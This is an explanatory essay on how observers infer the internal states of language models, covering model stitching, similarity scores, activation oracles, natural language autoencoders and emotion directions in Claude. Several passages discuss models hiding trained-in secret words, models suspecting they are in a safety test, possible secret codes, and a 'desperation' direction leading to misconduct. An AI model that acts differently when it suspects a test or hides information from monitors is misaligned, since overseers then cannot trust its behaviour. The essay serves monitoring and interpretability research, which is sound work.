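Many philosophers reply that the inference is to the best explanation, not a generalisation from the observer's own case. We believe in other people's pains, as physicists believe in electrons, because nothing else explains the observations so well. Pain explains why the child cries, holds her knee and avoids the bicycle the next day. The observer's own case only suggests the hypothesis. This reply is weaker when there is a good rival explanation, which is a problem when the system is a language model.

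Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand an unknown speaker. The interpreter knows neither what she means nor what she believes, and can't work out one before the other, because the sentences she accepts depend on both. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that most of her beliefs are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, and then works out what her words mean. In his example, a companion sees a ketch, a two-masted boat, sail past and admires the "yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. If the companion's eyesight is good and his other remarks make sense, he probably uses "yawl" to mean a ketch.

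Davidson thought that interpreters must be charitable, because if all of a creature's beliefs seemed false to us, we would have no reason to think it had any. Charity narrows the choice of translation but doesn't remove the indeterminacy that Quine described. It is also easier to apply to sentences than to internal states. The first researchers to probe Othello-GPT charitably assumed that it sorted discs into black and white, as a spectator would, and this led them to miss the simpler code it used.

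### Different bodies and borrowed words

Mill's first link is a body like his own. An octopus has a very different body, but it can be injured and has to find food, so the link partly holds. A language model has no tissue to damage. It also has a different history, because training adjusted its weights to predict text and then to give answers that people or other models scored highly. Fear may have helped our ancestors escape danger, but nothing in the model's training required it to escape anything.

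The model's words look like the best evidence for the analogy, but they may be the weakest. A sentence is evidence of a feeling to the extent that it is likelier with the feeling than without it:

strength of evidence = P(sentence | feeling) / P(sentence | no feeling)

Suppose frightened people say "I'm afraid" 50% of the time and calm people 1% of the time. The sentence is then 50 times as likely to come from a frightened person as from a calm one, so it is good evidence of fear. A language model has learned from the sentences of millions of frightened people, and can produce the same sentence in a suitable context just by predicting what comes next. If it would do so 50% of the time whether or not it felt anything, the ratio is one and the sentence is no evidence of feeling. Nobody knows the true numbers for a language model, but its training is a rival explanation for the sentence, and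 we know that training took place. This removes a reason to believe the model has the feeling, but doesn't give a reason to believe it lacks it.

The analogy is much better between two networks with the same design and similar training. Experimenters can also look inside both, as often and with as many pairs as they like, so the objection about a single box no longer applies.

### Stitching two networks together

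Suppose that networks A and B both sort photographs into categories. An experimenter keeps the early layers of A and the late layers of B, and joins them with a simple map S:

output = late_B( S( early_A(photograph) ) ), where S(h) = Mh + b

The experimenter freezes both networks and trains only the table M and the list b, so that the combined network does as well as possible at the task. If the combined network comes close to B's original accuracy, B's late layers can use A's states. Like a probe, the map has to be simple, because a powerful one could do the sorting itself.

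Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the test now called model stitching in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (2015). They could swap early layers between image classifiers with little loss of accuracy. Deeper layers were harder to swap, especially between a network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise places.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched together networks of the same design, some trained on labelled photographs and others on unlabelled ones. The combined networks lost little accuracy. States from a network that was wider, or had trained longer or on more data, could even improve a weaker network that received them.

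Stitching tests whether another network can use network A's internal states. Baker and colleagues distinguish between a state having a usable format and actually being used. In their terms, successful stitching shows that A's states are usable by a network that already exists, whereas a probe shows only that they are usable by something the observer has built. Stitching doesn't show how A itself uses them.

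A successful stitch also doesn't show that the two networks represent the same thing. Suppose that in a set of digit pictures, every 3 is red and every 7 is blue, and that network A sorts them by colour and network B by shape. A linear map can send A's "red" states to wherever B's late layers expect a 3. The combined network will then classify every picture in the set correctly, but it will mistake a blue 3 for a 7. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu found that this is a practical problem. They successfully stitched together networks with very different biases, and even stitched clusters of random noise into trained image classifiers. A successful stitch is better evidence that two networks represent the same thing if it also works on pictures where the features they might be representing, such as colour and shape, don't vary together.

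### Similarity scores

Researchers more often compare networks without running one inside the other, by checking, as in the tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, whether the two agree about which inputs are alike. If Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of inputs i and j in one network and Lᵢⱼ their similarity in the other, a common score is

score = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

Here the similarity of two states is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, after the average state is subtracted from each. The score is one when the two sets of similarities are proportional.

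However, large numbers dominate such a score, and a network may use large numbers for features that are easy to compute. Let a and b be independent signals, each equally often +1 and −1. One network has the state (3a, b), a second has only a, and a third has only b. The first network scores 0.99 with the second and 0.11 with the third. The score therefore gives b little weight, although the first network may need both signals equally for its task. A stitch would give the opposite impression of b, because a map from the state (3a, b) to the late layers of the third network could pass on b and ignore a.

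In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann showed that training produces this imbalance. They trained networks to compute several features of their inputs, some simple and some complex. Even when a network had learned two features equally well, the simpler one usually accounted for far more of the variation in its states. Features that a network learned earlier also tended to account for more of the variation. Two networks can therefore look alike because they share the simple features, even though they differ in the complex ones that determine their answers.

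Landau and Keren distinguish a modest and an ambitious reading of the convergence that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis describes. On the modest reading, models come to share a statistical model of whatever produced their data. On the ambitious reading, convergence is evidence that the models are recovering reality itself. Huh and colleagues connect this second reading with the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the world's structure.

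*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) gives the modest reading some support. Some models produce an embedding, a single list of numbers, for a whole passage. Jha and colleagues learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's without having both models' embeddings for any passage. The translations came close to the true embeddings, with cosine similarities of up to 0.92. But all of the models had learned from human writing, so the result could come from similar training text rather than from the reality that text describes.

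Gröger and colleagues corrected for accidental correlations, which removed much of the reported agreement between models. The agreement that survived concerned local structure, so they call their view "Aristotelian". An observer who hopes to read one model by using another might need only local agreement to recognise that two passages are alike. Landau and Keren doubt that anyone can assess a state's content without specifying a task, and none of these agreement scores is tied to one.

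### Asking a copy of the model

If we can trust an analogy between two systems because they are built alike, the best observer of a model should be a copy of it. Patchscopes, a method Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a model to interpret its own internal states without any additional training. An experimenter takes a state from one run of the model and inserts it at a blank position in a second prompt, with an instruction to repeat or describe whatever is there. The model then continues the text as if it had computed that state while processing the second prompt.

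Models do this unreliably without specific training, so Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) trained them to do it. Their method, LatentQA, pairs internal states with questions and known answers. For example, the states might come from a conversation with a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. Besides questions about instructions, they used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive, and a task for which any text can supply the answers. In that task, the oracle receives the states for up to 20 tokens and has to predict the tokens before or after them. The training set had about a million examples. The oracle is a copy of the model with a small set of trained adjustments to its weights. If h is its own state at a blank position and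 v the state to be read, the researchers replace h with

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

where |h| is the length of h. The foreign state keeps its direction and takes on the scale of the oracle's own. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), then h′ is (3, 9). Later designs give the oracle more to read. The recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) feeds states from every layer of the model into the matching layers of the oracle.

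An oracle might use a shortcut called text inversion, recovering the input text from the states and then answering as any reader of that text could. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with facts that were never in the text. They trained a model on biographies of 100 invented people and then gave it only "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to name Maria's favourite food from the model's states. It was a copy of the model from before that training, so it could not have remembered the answer. With the open models, full training raised accuracy on such questions from about 5% to about 14%, and a Claude model's oracle reached 35%. The low scores may partly reflect how the models stored the facts, since the models could answer open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

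In another test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word that it had been trained never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. The oracles beat all such methods on three kinds of secret, though on one of these an approach that used only the model's text did better. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

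An oracle's stated confidence is little help in judging its answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that written confidence barely predicts whether an answer is right, and reports the same problem in its own experiments. It also cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep those that agree, but this won't catch a mistake the oracle makes every time.

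An oracle's failure to report something is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a state contains from what an oracle can put into words, and examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A copy with altered weights differs slightly from the original, so the analogy is imperfect even here.

### Descriptions that can be turned back into states

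Oracles need training questions with known answers, which are scarce for the states people most want to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for them by using two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, turns a state h into a written description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the state. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

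loss = average of |h − reconstruct(z)|²

Both copies are first trained on ordinary summaries of the text that led up to the state, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. The verbaliser is then rewarded for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the state. The reconstructions capture about 30 or 40% of the variation after training on summaries, and between 60 and 80% after full training.

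The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then dropped the rabbit about half the time, usually ending the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. In a second test, the prompt was for an odd number but revealed that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change of state did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a word more likely.

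A third check used the training data. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data for faulty examples and found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language.

The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction most on average, but deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more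 than deleting an irrelevant one. So the verbaliser can be rewarded for a wrong detail if that detail improves the reconstruction.

A description might pick out an internal state without accurately describing it, much as a cloakroom ticket picks out a coat. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) considers this possibility and cites Chalnev, who independently invented a similar system. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a secret code in the wording, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly. But those edits preserve false details, so they can't show whether the details help identify the state.

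*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) traces part of the problem to the reward. Suppose one description fits the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and a vaguer one also fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess is (0, 0) in both cases, with a squared error of one, so the verbaliser gains nothing by giving the more informative description. Chen therefore rewards descriptions for narrowing the range of possible states. In three families of open models, this slowed the growth of unsupported details while keeping descriptions as useful as before. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

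A decoder may invent plausible answers because the state is a poor match for it, because it had too little supervision, or because of its own habits as a language model, according to *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026). The last cause resembles judging others by oneself, since the decoder fills gaps with what its own training makes likely. A simple check is to swap in a different state and see whether the answer changes, because an answer that stays the same didn't come from the state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies this check to its own method.

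These counts of inventions cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check against that text. For a claim such as "the model suspects a test", there is nothing to check against. If a state comes from a baking recipe and its description mentions dogs, the model probably wasn't computing anything about dogs. But the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* holds that nobody can rule out that it was, and so doesn't call the description false.

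Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used the descriptions to measure suspicion of a test and checked whether it changed as expected. It appeared more often in safety tests than in real use, and making the tests more realistic reduced it. Their method found suspicion in two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, and both were conversations about designing tests. This is decent evidence that the descriptions reflect something about testing, but it is still hard to tell whether the model suspects a test or is just dealing with the subject of tests.

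### Fear and desperation

The riskiest comparisons with ourselves are in the names researchers give to directions. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts, including desperation. They concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. They did not claim that Claude feels anything, as Goldenberg (2026) points out in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* Even so, *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) notes that such names affect how people monitor a model and whether they think its welfare counts.

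Sofroniew and colleagues tested the outer two of Mill's three links, using a situation in a text in place of an event in the body. The directions respond to suitable situations across many kinds of text, and adding them to the model's states changes its preferences and how often it misbehaves. The directions also relate to each other much as human emotions do, with similar emotions close together and the main differences corresponding to pleasantness and intensity.

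The middle link is the one in doubt. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that this is evidence of emotion concepts but not of complete emotions. A novelist can use the concept of desperation to shape every line of a desperate character's dialogue while being perfectly content. The model represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, and its directions for the present speaker overlap with directions taken from stories about third parties. We would expect this if the model applied a general knowledge of emotions to whichever speaker it was writing for, including the assistant. It doesn't rule out complete emotions, since people may also use some of the same machinery for their own fear and for other people's. The human-like arrangement of the emotions doesn't help decide either, because a model could learn it from human writing.

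The effects on behaviour are real in either case. If the assistant is one of the characters, a direction that makes it act desperately can lead to real misconduct, and "desperation" may be a good label for predicting what it will do. The label predicts its behaviour less well where human desperation depends on something the model lacks, such as a racing heart or exhaustion.

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* calls for tests that go beyond steering. If a direction represents valence, meaning how good or bad things are for the system, its value should change as an expected reward approaches and should reflect how much reward is still to come. We would not expect either from a direction that only makes cheerful words more likely. The paper's test case is a model that learned to navigate mazes for rewards. Manipulating reward-related directions in that model also changed its behaviour in other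 domains, which shows that the directions have broad effects but does not justify calling them "pleasure".

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found emotion directions that changed behaviour in models much smaller than Claude, some with as few as 124 million weights. Few people would say that a program of that size is afraid when a researcher adds its "fear" direction. Anyone who says Claude is afraid based on the same kind of experiment needs a further reason. The most obvious one is that Claude talks about fear much more like a person does, but Claude's training on human writing weakens that evidence.
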